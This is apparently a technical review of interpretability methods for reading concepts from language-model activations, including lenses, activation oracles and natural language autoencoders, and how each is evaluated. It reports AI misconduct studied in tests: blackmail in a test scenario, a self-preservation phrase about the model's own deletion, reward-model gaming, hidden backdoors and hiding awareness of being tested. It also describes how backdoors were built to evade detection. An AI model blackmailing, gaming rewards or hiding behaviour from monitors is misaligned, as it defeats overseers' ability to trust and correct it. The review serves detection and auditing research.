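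The second step depends on the model continuing to represent the concept while it processes unrelated text. To test this, the researchers split single-token words into fragments, so that "airport" became "air" and "port". They then compared each resulting vector with the J-lens vectors of 500 words. The closest match was the original word 98.0% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the model. For vectors built directly from the fragments, the figure was at most 66.8%.

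Finding a concept from scratch is harder. Across 2,400 prompts and five models, the Concept Lens had the right concept in its top ten at some layer 36.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. The Concept Lens's rate rose to 54.5% when the clues and matrices came from the *R-lens*, a variant of the J-lens that uses layerwise relevance propagation in the backward pass (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Layerwise relevance propagation divides an output among the inputs that contributed to it.

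Most of the failures came from the first step. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and lens.

The first step also brings in information from outside the activation. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time, so they could often work it out from the text alone. The third step guards against this by scoring candidates on how well they match the activation, not on how likely the model was to propose them. It can't help when the right concept isn't among the candidates, and a related but wrong one may then rank highly. Swapping the derived vectors moved the models' answers in the expected direction, which is evidence that the vectors capture something the models use.

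The method can also find descriptions that are not names. Gong and colleagues gave a model two similar puzzles, one of which contradicted itself, and the model answered both with "Noor is the youngest". The Concept Lens found "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the other.

*LatentLens* compares an activation with stored activations of real text. If the closest matches all come from passages about black holes, the activation probably carries that concept, however many tokens its name has. But the matches depend on the stored text, and two activations can be similar for other reasons, such as grammar.

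### The oracle lens

For longer phrases, Gurnee and colleagues built the *oracle lens*, which uses two additional language models. They first trained a *reconstructor* to produce a template vector for any phrase. They then kept the reconstructor fixed and trained the *oracle* to take an activation and write a short list of phrases. They trained the oracle by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The reward was the share of the activation that a weighted sum of the phrases' template vectors, with no negative weights, could rebuild.

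For Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the whitened variance on average. Whitening rescales activations so that every direction varies equally, which stops a few high-variance directions from dominating the score.

At an ordinary word in the blackmail transcript, the phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". For a piece of faulty code, the oracle produced "TypeError: dictionary changed", the error the code was likely to raise. At most positions the phrases resembled the upcoming text, but at line breaks and punctuation they often read like comments on the situation. For example, one phrase at the timestamp of an email about wiping the AI system was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let the model continue from the same point, it produced only expected text such as "2 hours ago".

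The oracle can still add details that aren't in the activation. Its reward depends only on the phrases' vectors, so if "expose his affair" and "expose his fraud" had nearly the same vector, the oracle would earn about the same reward for either. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this is less of a problem with a frozen reconstructor than with one that keeps learning, because a frozen one can't adapt to details the oracle invents.

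### Asking questions about an activation

Other methods let a researcher ask a language model about an activation. The researcher inserts the activation into the model's input in place of a token's starting vector and adds a question such as "What language is this text in?" Patchscopes, an early version, needed little preparation, but later work that Gong and colleagues cite found that familiar word associations could override the information in the activation.

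*LatentQA* introduced a way to train such a model on activations paired with questions and answers. In one example from its dataset, a user asks an assistant to include a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions logical paradoxes. Researchers therefore train the model on answers they already know from the conversation. *Activation oracles* add an earlier stage of training on a general task, such as reproducing the text that came before the activation.

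Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several activation oracles on Opus 4.6. An earlier training stage improved the oracles' answers on new kinds of question. But simple rewording could raise or lower a test score by 10%, and on one test, some oracles with extensive earlier training ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text instead.

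The oracles also gave confident answers that were made up. When asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, one gave a made-up explanation about how memorable a brand name was. Questions make such errors more likely because they suggest a plausible answer. If someone asks whether the model represents a user as Russian, an oracle could say yes without using the activation at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their oracles on only one narrow dataset of questions, which probably made them less reliable than better-trained oracles would be.

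### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the *reconstructor* tries to turn the text back into the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two together to minimise the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. They report the result as

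variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, the verbalizer sometimes drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60% to 80%.

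NLAs have helped researchers identify possible causes of strange behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When one user wrote about drinking vodka at three in the morning, the model replied in Russian. The NLA's text described the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had a prompt translated into English but an untranslated response, and they later found such examples.

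In a more controlled test, AI agents had to find out why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its developers had secretly trained it to do whatever it believed would score well with *reward models*, the models that grade answers during training. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA found the cause 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even with other interpretability tools.

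This success doesn't prove that the NLA found the secret in the activations. The model's training included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, and the NLA sometimes named that study even on general prompts. The verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so its own weights held some knowledge of the documents. An auditor can use the information wherever it came from, but a claim about what the model was thinking at a particular moment needs evidence that the information came from the activation.

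### Invented details

NLAs often make false claims about the text a model has read. On a prompt about a rabbit, one NLA quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. On a passage about Korean history, another named a historical source that the passage didn't mention.

The reward can favour such errors. Suppose an activation comes from a text about a Korean dynasty, and an explanation that mentions only the dynasty gives a reconstruction error of 0.40. Adding the name of one of its kings might reduce the error to 0.35, because the reconstructor associates the king with things that are in the text. Training would then reward the addition, even if the text never mentions the king.

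Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations and found a pattern that fits this account. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the text, and then unrelated false claims. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly constant during training, so the explanations didn't become more accurate as the reconstruction improved.

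Two other signs were more useful in practice. Claims about a text's general subject were more often true than claims that gave specific names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that appeared once. Recurrence is limited as evidence because neighbouring activations are similar and could lead the verbalizer to make the same mistake.

The two copies could also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

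### Checking claims about thoughts

Readers can easily catch a false quotation in NLA text by looking at the prompt, but they can't check a claim that the model suspects a test this way because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. Anthropic reports that NLA text showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on under 1% of conversations from ordinary use.

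Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should affect the suspicion and checked whether the NLA's text changed too. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, and the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same on all of them. This fits their interpretation, but a verbalizer that only detected the style of an exam question would give the same result. On all six evaluations where they tried it, the measured suspicion also rose when they added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. That is better evidence that the verbalizer responds to the activation, though it doesn't establish how strongly the model suspects a test under normal conditions.

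The NLA can also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it in writing. One reason is that the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but the NLA's text didn't mention the suspicion even at tokens next to the written statement.

Editing an explanation gives a more direct test. Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", which the NLA's explanation had already mentioned at the end of the previous line. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse" instead, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation changed the rhyme about half the time. This confirms that the edited concepts affect the output, but not that the rest of the explanation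 is true.

Comparing an NLA's readings with those of another method can provide a further check. Gurnee and colleagues scored activations by how highly the J-lens ranked "fictional" and "simulation" compared with unrelated words. On a sample from transcripts of Opus 4.6, this score distinguished positions where an NLA had found suspicion of a test from other positions, with an AUC of 0.853. The two methods disagreed about the user who mentioned vodka, since the J-lens showed no Russian words before that point. The NLA may well have been right, because the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The J-lens readings also came from one layer and only the top 25 tokens, so the lack of Russian words is weak evidence against the NLA's reading.

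### Why Anthropic is pursuing text

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how a network works. That has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Over the year before the update, the team therefore shifted towards safety work that should be useful immediately or within about 18 months.

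A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it does. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and cites a similar finding from OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. AI systems have also attacked people's computers and tried to hide forbidden actions. Explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was thinking when it acted, and a paragraph of text is easier to search and compare than thousands of ranked lists.

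These methods take a lot of compute, which limits how widely anyone can use them. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and in May 2026 Anthropic considered it impractical to run one on every token of a long transcript. By December, tools that translate activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

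## Which methods find a known concept most reliably?

To compare methods, researchers need cases where they already know which concept an activation should carry. Some write prompts that can't be answered without a particular unstated concept, and the J-lens does best on these. Others train a hidden property into a model and check whether a method can find it. No method works in every test of this second kind, and simple baselines such as counting words sometimes do nearly as well.

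### Six sets of prompts

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a single-token concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The examples below are typical of such sets. Most come from *R-lens*, a post that tested the lens of that name on similar prompts.

| Set | Example | Concept to find |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun | Mars |
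| Multilingual | The opposite of "grande", asked in Spanish | small |
| Order of operations | (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 | 21 |
| Association | A shopper whom strangers whisper about and photograph | fame |
| Poetry | A couplet's first line, about a wagging tail in the fog | dog |
| Typo | A reservation at a "resturant" | restaurant |

For each prompt, the researchers chose one token position and applied the lens there at every layer. A concept counts as found at k if it is among the top k tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts found. They summarized pass@k as the area under its curve against the logarithm of k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

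If r is a concept's best rank at any layer and K is the largest k on the plot, that concept contributes roughly

1 − log r / log K

With K = 1,000, a best rank of 1 contributes 1, a rank of 10 contributes 0.67, and a rank of 100 contributes 0.33. Moving a concept from 10th place to first therefore counts as much as moving it from 1,000th to 100th. A lens that ranks half the concepts first and misses the rest scores 0.50. A lens that ranks every concept 30th scores 0.51, even though someone who reads only its top ten tokens would find none of the concepts.

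The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association prompts and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on association and poetry it found almost nothing. In those two sets the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token was unlikely to show "fame" or "dog". The J-lens directions also had larger effects on the model's output in ablations and swaps.

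### How the test decides the winner

The order reversed when Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each lens matched the model's next-token predictions. The tuned lens was best at every layer, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. They consider this a strength of the J-lens, because the lens isn't meant to predict the output.

For the earlier question about the legs of the animal that spins webs, one lens might rank "spider" first and "8" 40th, and another might do the reverse. The first would score higher on a test of intermediate concepts, and the second on a test of next-token prediction. The six prompt sets test only for the intermediate concept, so they suit a reader who wants to know how the model got to its answer. A reader who wants to know when the model settled on its answer needs the next-token test.

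A lens may miss a concept because the model failed to work it out, or reached the answer without it by a shortcut. The R-lens evaluation therefore includes only the multihop and multilingual questions that each model could answer. This removes many of the failures but not the shortcuts, so even a perfect lens might score below 1.

Pass@k also ignores false positives. A lens gets full credit for showing "Mars" once, however many irrelevant words it shows at the same position. Counting a hit at any layer makes chance hits more likely too. Suppose an irrelevant word has a 2% chance of entering the top ten at one layer. If the lists at 60 layers were independent, the chance that it would appear at least once is

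1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

Neighbouring layers give similar lists, so the real figure would be lower. If the 60 layers amounted to ten independent lists, it would be 18%. Chance may also help some lenses more than others. The tuned lens tends to show the same answer from layer to layer, so other words have fewer chances to appear in its lists. Looking for "Mars" in the lists for unrelated prompts would show how much of a lens's score comes from chance.

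The R-lens researchers instead averaged pass@10 over layers. If one lens shows a concept at 5 of 60 layers and another shows it at 30, they score equally under the any-layer rule, but averaging gives them 8% and 50% for that concept. Averaging therefore favours lenses that show a concept consistently, which helps with tracing a computation through the layers. One correct appearance may be enough to decide whether the concept was there at all, provided that the reader can recognise it.

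### Replications on open models

The closest replication reuses the original prompts and score. It comes from *The Jacobian lens*, part of an online guide, and covers readouts from layers 1 to 23:

| Set | J-lens | Logit lens | Original lead of the J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 | Substantial |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 | Substantial |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 | Modest |
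| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 | Substantial |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 | Modest |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 | Substantial |

The J-lens again scored higher than the logit lens on all six sets, but by different margins than in the original test. It doubled the logit lens's score on multihop prompts, where its original lead was modest, and barely led on poetry. Both lenses scored close to zero on association and poetry. With so few layers, the model may not have represented an upcoming rhyme or a passage's theme at all, in which case those two sets are a poor test of either lens.

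In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda's team reproduced several of the original experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They used similar settings, but averaged the Jacobian over 25 prompts instead of 1,000 and skipped the first four tokens of each prompt. They also built a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from just four prompts, in about an hour on eight GPUs. The lens seemed to do reasonably well on the tests, though they didn't check it closely. Nanda advises matching the difficulty of the prompts to the model, because a weaker model can't do as many steps without writing them out.

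A replication on GPT-2 measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens lost to the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium. Building the J-lens from 150 text sequences instead of 30 made no difference. The J-lens also lost this kind of test in the original study, and the replication didn't test intermediate concepts, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result on them. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

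In the GPT-2 experiment, the J-lens was also worse at ranking the tokens that came one to five places later. This is harder to dismiss than the experiment's other results because the J-lens is built from effects on later positions. Its average also covers positions much further ahead, but the result is still evidence against treating a J-lens list as a forecast of the next few words.

The same experiment shows how a rank-based score can mislead. With only the largest 1% of its matrix entries kept, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across the 60 prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right answer in a next-token test, so a lens can score well by showing them regardless of what the activation contains.

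### Learned directions for labelled concepts

Pass@k can't be applied directly to probes and SAEs because they don't rank a vocabulary. Researchers instead test whether a probe or SAE direction can distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the labels of SAE features, and a language model wrote texts with and without each one. Supervised directions, including the difference of means, detected the concepts best, and the SAE features were not competitive. The SAEs were at a disadvantage in one way, because the supervised methods learned from examples of each concept, whereas an SAE feature had only its label, which might have been wrong.

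Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) removed that disadvantage in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained probes on 113 labelled datasets, some using SAE features as input and others using the raw activations. They also tested harder conditions that might favour a dictionary of meaningful features, such as few training examples, wrong labels or a change in the type of text. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Neither study tests how well SAEs find concepts that nobody has labelled.

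There are few direct comparisons between lenses and learned methods. Gurnee and colleagues gave the J-lens to an AI agent that investigates odd behaviour in models. In Nanda's reading, the agent did moderately better with the J-lens than with SAEs. Compared with using natural language autoencoders, he reads it as doing about as well in some cases but much worse on language switching and reward hacking. Nanda is not certain the reference answers were right, because accepting them requires some trust in natural language autoencoders.

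Methods can also be compared by how early in the network they make a concept readable. The R-lens researchers trained linear probes to distinguish ten items of one kind, such as ten famous athletes, and noted the first layer at which accuracy reached 99%. The J-lens generally did not show the concept until a later layer. For "Michael Jordan", for example, it first showed "basketball" at layer 20. The probes had an easier task, with ten possible answers instead of a whole vocabulary. A probe for athletes could also be accurate based on the name alone, before the model had retrieved the sport. The researchers treat the probes' result as only a crude limit.

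*U-Space* offers evidence that directions built without labels can transfer better than learned ones. Braun, Loose and colleagues took the J-lens vectors for words of doubt, such as words for ambiguity or missing information, and subtracted the vectors for words of certainty. They used the result to predict which of a model's answers were wrong. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, their method outperformed established ones and transferred to new tasks more reliably than estimators trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect.

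Wrong answers tend to be longer, so length alone is a strong baseline for this task. Braun and colleagues repeated the comparison controlling for length, and their score still did better. However, the score multiplies the reading from the J-lens directions by the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, so its success can't be credited to the directions alone.

### Finding what fine-tuning changed

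In the remaining tests, researchers use a *model organism*, a model they trained to have a property they want to study. The method has to find the property without access to the training data.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly finetuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For example, some had learned false facts and others had learned to keep a word secret. Their method, the *Activation Difference Lens* (ADL), runs the finetuned model and the original on 10,000 random web texts and averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. The logit lens or Patchscopes then turns that difference into tokens. For a model trained on lists of numbers to express a love of cats, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", even though the web texts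 had nothing to do with cats.

The team gave an AI agent these tokens and text the model wrote with the difference added to its activations. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting, because mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed them. A method that succeeds on narrowly trained models may therefore fail on a model with more varied training.

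In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested ADL and several alternatives on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, including one that made the model bring up whales when the prompt contained a certain string. They scored each method by how highly it ranked a word naming the behaviour among 72,558 tokens, where 1 is best.

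They compared weights as well as activations. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the original model's version from the suspect model's and took the strongest output directions of the difference. They decoded these directions with the logit lens, the J-lens and the *J++-lens*. The J++-lens averages Jacobians separately over eight clusters of activations, then weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate concepts. Because it fits the cluster weights to labelled tasks, it is partly a learned lens. The simplest method, *Diff Mining*, uses no lens and lists the tokens whose output scores the fine-tuning raised most often on ordinary text.

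The table lists the ranks for the whale backdoor and for three versions built to evade detection. In the first version, training penalised the whale words on prompts without the trigger. In the second, the researchers rearranged and rescaled the network's hidden units without changing its behaviour. In the third, they trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Whale words penalised | Units rearranged | Only reading matrices trained |
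|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 18 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, logit lens (ADL) | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J-lens | 22 | 616 | 22 | 1 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

On the ordinary backdoor, the plain comparison of outputs did as well as the best lens. It and ADL both failed once training had removed the whale words from ordinary text. The weight comparison still worked after that change but failed on the other two. An auditor would therefore need both kinds of comparison. The attacker in the first evasion had an unrealistic advantage, because the penalised words were also used for scoring.

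The J-lens's poor result on weights again depends on how one combines layers. The overall rank comes from summing a token's scores over layers 8 to 31. The J-lens raised the same irrelevant tokens at many layers, which pushed "whale" down to 43rd overall. The word's median rank across those layers was 7, compared with 48 for the logit lens. Across 12 settings covering all five backdoors with and without the penalty, the J-lens improved the median rank in 10 but rarely improved the overall rank. The J++-lens improved the overall rank in all 12 and put a target word in the top ten in 11.

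Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, the methods didn't rank the target words highly in the control. The exception was a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. In one version, the methods ranked refusal words as highly for the control as for the backdoored model, so the rankings showed that the training involved refusals but not that a trigger could switch them off. The methods would probably flag a harmless model trained to talk about whales just as they flagged the one with the whale backdoor. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, but the share could be much smaller in a real attack.

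### Does the model know it is being tested?

Whether a model recognises a test can change from one prompt to the next, whereas a backdoor is a fixed property of the model. Monitors usually look for this recognition in the model's written reasoning, but they can miss it if the model doesn't mention it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models that use Python type hints more often when a task looks like a test. In one model, a 65.3% gap in type hints between tests and ordinary use remained after the researchers resampled the reasoning to remove mentions of being tested.

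In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its response, as a visible label, whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and to avoid mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. When told in the system prompt that the conversation was not an evaluation, the model wrote the symbol in less than 1% of responses on every dataset reported.

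They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations with ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring evaluation-related words in the J-lens, and activation oracles, the models that answer questions about an activation. They built every method on the original Qwen model, so none used information about what the symbol meant. All three kinds worked best at the position just before the model starts to reason. The table gives the AUC at that position for the best version of each kind, with 0.5 being chance.

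| Prompts | Linear probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The J-lens has the best median of the three methods, but on BBH all three do worse than checking only the prompt's first word, which is always "Answer" or "Make" and predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians are 0.657 for the J-lens, 0.562 for the oracle and 0.527 for the probe. No method did better than chance on Triggers, one of the two sets designed to study evaluation awareness.

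Reporting the best of many versions also inflates the scores. The oracle's best question had a median AUC of 0.632, and the same question scored 0.362 when the researchers switched off the oracle's training. But the untrained model's own best result from the same 18 options was 0.580, so most of the apparent benefit of training came from the choice of question.

Probe scores also depended on position. Another probe reached a median of 0.641 at the start of the reasoning, but later in the reasoning the probes fell to about chance on WildChat and Triggers. Scores from the response are less certain because the researchers could use only positions before the symbol appeared, which left fewer and less balanced examples.

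The symbol is an imperfect label, which may explain some of the failures. It appeared mostly on prompts that looked like exam questions, and was slightly less common where the original model had expressed suspicion about a request's purpose. A readout that detected this suspicion would have scored badly even if it was right about what the model represented. Donnelly and colleagues still consider this an easy case, because the cues were obvious and the model did eventually signal its recognition.

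### Word counts and topics

Hidden properties often correlate with particular words in the prompt, so a detector should at least beat a method that uses only the text. In a comment on *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, one reader reports such a test on a model trained to follow hints without saying so. The J-lens detected hint-following with an AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on weighted word counts. This margin was smaller than the minimum the reader had set in advance.

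The reader also applied the J-lens to versions of the prompts without hints, keeping the labels from the originals. With no hints to detect, the AUC should have been about 0.5. It was 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The reader describes this as chance, but the interval excludes 0.5. Part of the 0.746 may therefore reflect something else that the two versions share, such as the difficulty of the question.

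*A topic detector, not a lie detector* describes a similar problem in a small pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that gives officially approved answers on some subjects. The experiment paired 95 sensitive prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as a question about whether Taiwan is a sovereign country and the same question about Iceland. The J-lens score for words that the model's answer avoided separated sensitive prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.97 for proper nouns, but only 0.55 for all kinds of words. The logit lens reached 0.72 on the same task.

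The high score for proper nouns had little to do with concealment. Non-sensitive prompts about China produced 89% of the same signal. For "Taiwan", "Hong" and "Kong", the AUCs against harmless controls were 0.513, 0.581 and 0.446. The lens had correctly detected that the model was processing a text about Taiwan, but this was already clear from the prompt.

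## Does the model use the directions that the methods find?

A method can detect "spider" reliably even if the model never uses the direction that the method found. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change an activation along that direction partway through the model's computation and check how the output changes.

### Ablation, steering and swaps

*Ablation* removes the activation's component along a direction v of length 1:

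ablated activation = h − (v · h) v

*Steering* adds the direction at a chosen strength α:

steered activation = h + α v

A *swap* exchanges two concepts. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the vectors for "spider" and "ant", and let c be the two amounts for which V c comes closest to h. Gurnee and colleagues compute c with the pseudoinverse of V, exchange its entries to get σ(c), and write the difference back:

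swapped activation = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors doesn't change. With thousands of entries, that is usually most of it.

Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8) for "ant". The activation (2.6, 0.8) then contains 2 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant".

| Intervention | Result | Amount of "spider" | Amount of "ant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 |
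| Ablate "spider" | (0, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 |
| Steer towards "ant" at strength 1 | (3.2, 1.6) | 2 | 2 |
| Swap | (2.2, 1.6) | 1 | 2 |
| Swap at double strength | (1.8, 2.4) | 0 | 3 |

Ablation overshoots here because the "ant" vector points partly along the "spider" vector, and ablation removes that overlap too.

If ablating the "spider" direction makes the answer wrong, the answer depended on something along that direction. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have a second copy of the concept or rebuild it later. Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but they might do so even if the model never activates that direction on its own. A swap tests the most specific prediction, that the answer will change from "8" to "6". General damage could stop the model from answering "8", but is unlikely to make it answer "6".

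### What a random direction controls for

Any large change to an activation will disturb the output, which is why amnesic probing included random removals as a control. The random removal has to change the activation as much as the removal being tested, and removing the same number of directions doesn't guarantee that. Removing ten random directions from an activation with 5,120 entries removes only 0.2% of its squared length on average. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) compared this with removing the ten most active J-lens directions in Qwen3.6-27B, which moved the activation about five times as far.

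A J-lens vector could beat a random direction of equal length just because later layers amplify it more. Ostrow and colleagues measured how strongly the final layer responds to small changes, and found larger effects along the averaged Jacobian's leading directions, and along those where activations vary most, than along random ones. On Qwen3-14B, the high-variance directions matched the Jacobian's after the first five. The vector for an unrelated word is a stricter control, because it comes from the same method and differs mainly in its concept.

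### Swapping an unstated step

Gurnee and colleagues made several swaps. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6". In the couplet about a soldier marching into the night, they replaced the planned rhyme "fight" with "light", and the second line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model was using the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

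In another test, the model was given a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the directions for these words reversed the model's choice in both cases, although it output only a letter.

The researchers ran a more systematic test on 50 factual questions, each with one unstated step. They replaced the intermediate concept with a random alternative of the same type and counted a swap as successful only if the answer matching the new concept became the model's top choice. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

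They also tested whether swapping one vector would change the answers to several questions. Replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the right ones for China. Across countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may do arithmetic on small numbers without these directions, or the vectors for number words may be poor matches for the directions it does use.

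The J-lens also did better than the other lenses. On questions with an unstated step, ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as ablating the logit lens or tuned lens direction, measured by KL divergence. On all three models, swaps along J-lens directions also changed the answer as intended substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions.

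A broader ablation had similar results. At each token, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, perhaps because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

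These interventions swapped concepts at every token position and usually over many layers, which gives the model little chance to restore the original concept. When Dawlah and colleagues exchanged "doctor" and "nurse" at only one layer and one position in three open models, the probability of the other word rose by at most 0.0048.

### Does the swap smuggle in the answer?

The vector for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6". Swapping the animal vectors would then also partly swap the number vectors, and the experiment would work even if the model never used the animal to find the number.

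Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concept or the answer itself at different depths. If swapping the intermediate concept worked only through hidden answer components, both swaps should take effect at the same layers. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to look up the number of legs.

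Nanda considered a related explanation for questions such as the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might combine a general "Frenchness" direction with a "capital city" direction to get Paris, without working out France as a separate step. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same depth, so the timing result counts against this explanation too. But the result doesn't rule it out for every question, because when Nanda's team reproduced the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

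The broad range of questions is further evidence, because a "France" vector that contained some "Paris" could explain only the changed capital. The vector would also need components for the language and the continent to explain the other answers.

### Changing a thought or changing the words

Nanda finds the rhyme, the choice between A and B, and the multi-step arithmetic especially convincing, because they are hard to explain without an intermediate step that the model uses. For the arithmetic, concept vectors built from differences between average activations worked at the same depths as the J-lens. Those vectors didn't come from the J-lens, so its peculiarities are unlikely to explain the result.

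Nanda is less persuaded by interventions that researchers judge from longer sampled responses. In the blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" could bring out harmful behaviour that the model otherwise didn't show. They think this happened because the ablation suppressed the model's recognition that it was in a test. But the ablation also makes the model less likely to *write* that the situation looks fake, and what it has written affects what it does next. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the original model never resorted to blackmail, even in responses that didn't mention a test.

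Errors in a J-lens vector may also matter more for interventions than for reading. Ablating the vector removes only the part of a concept that it captures. Pushing the activation further in the opposite direction can compensate, but it also increases the unintended change caused by the vector's errors.

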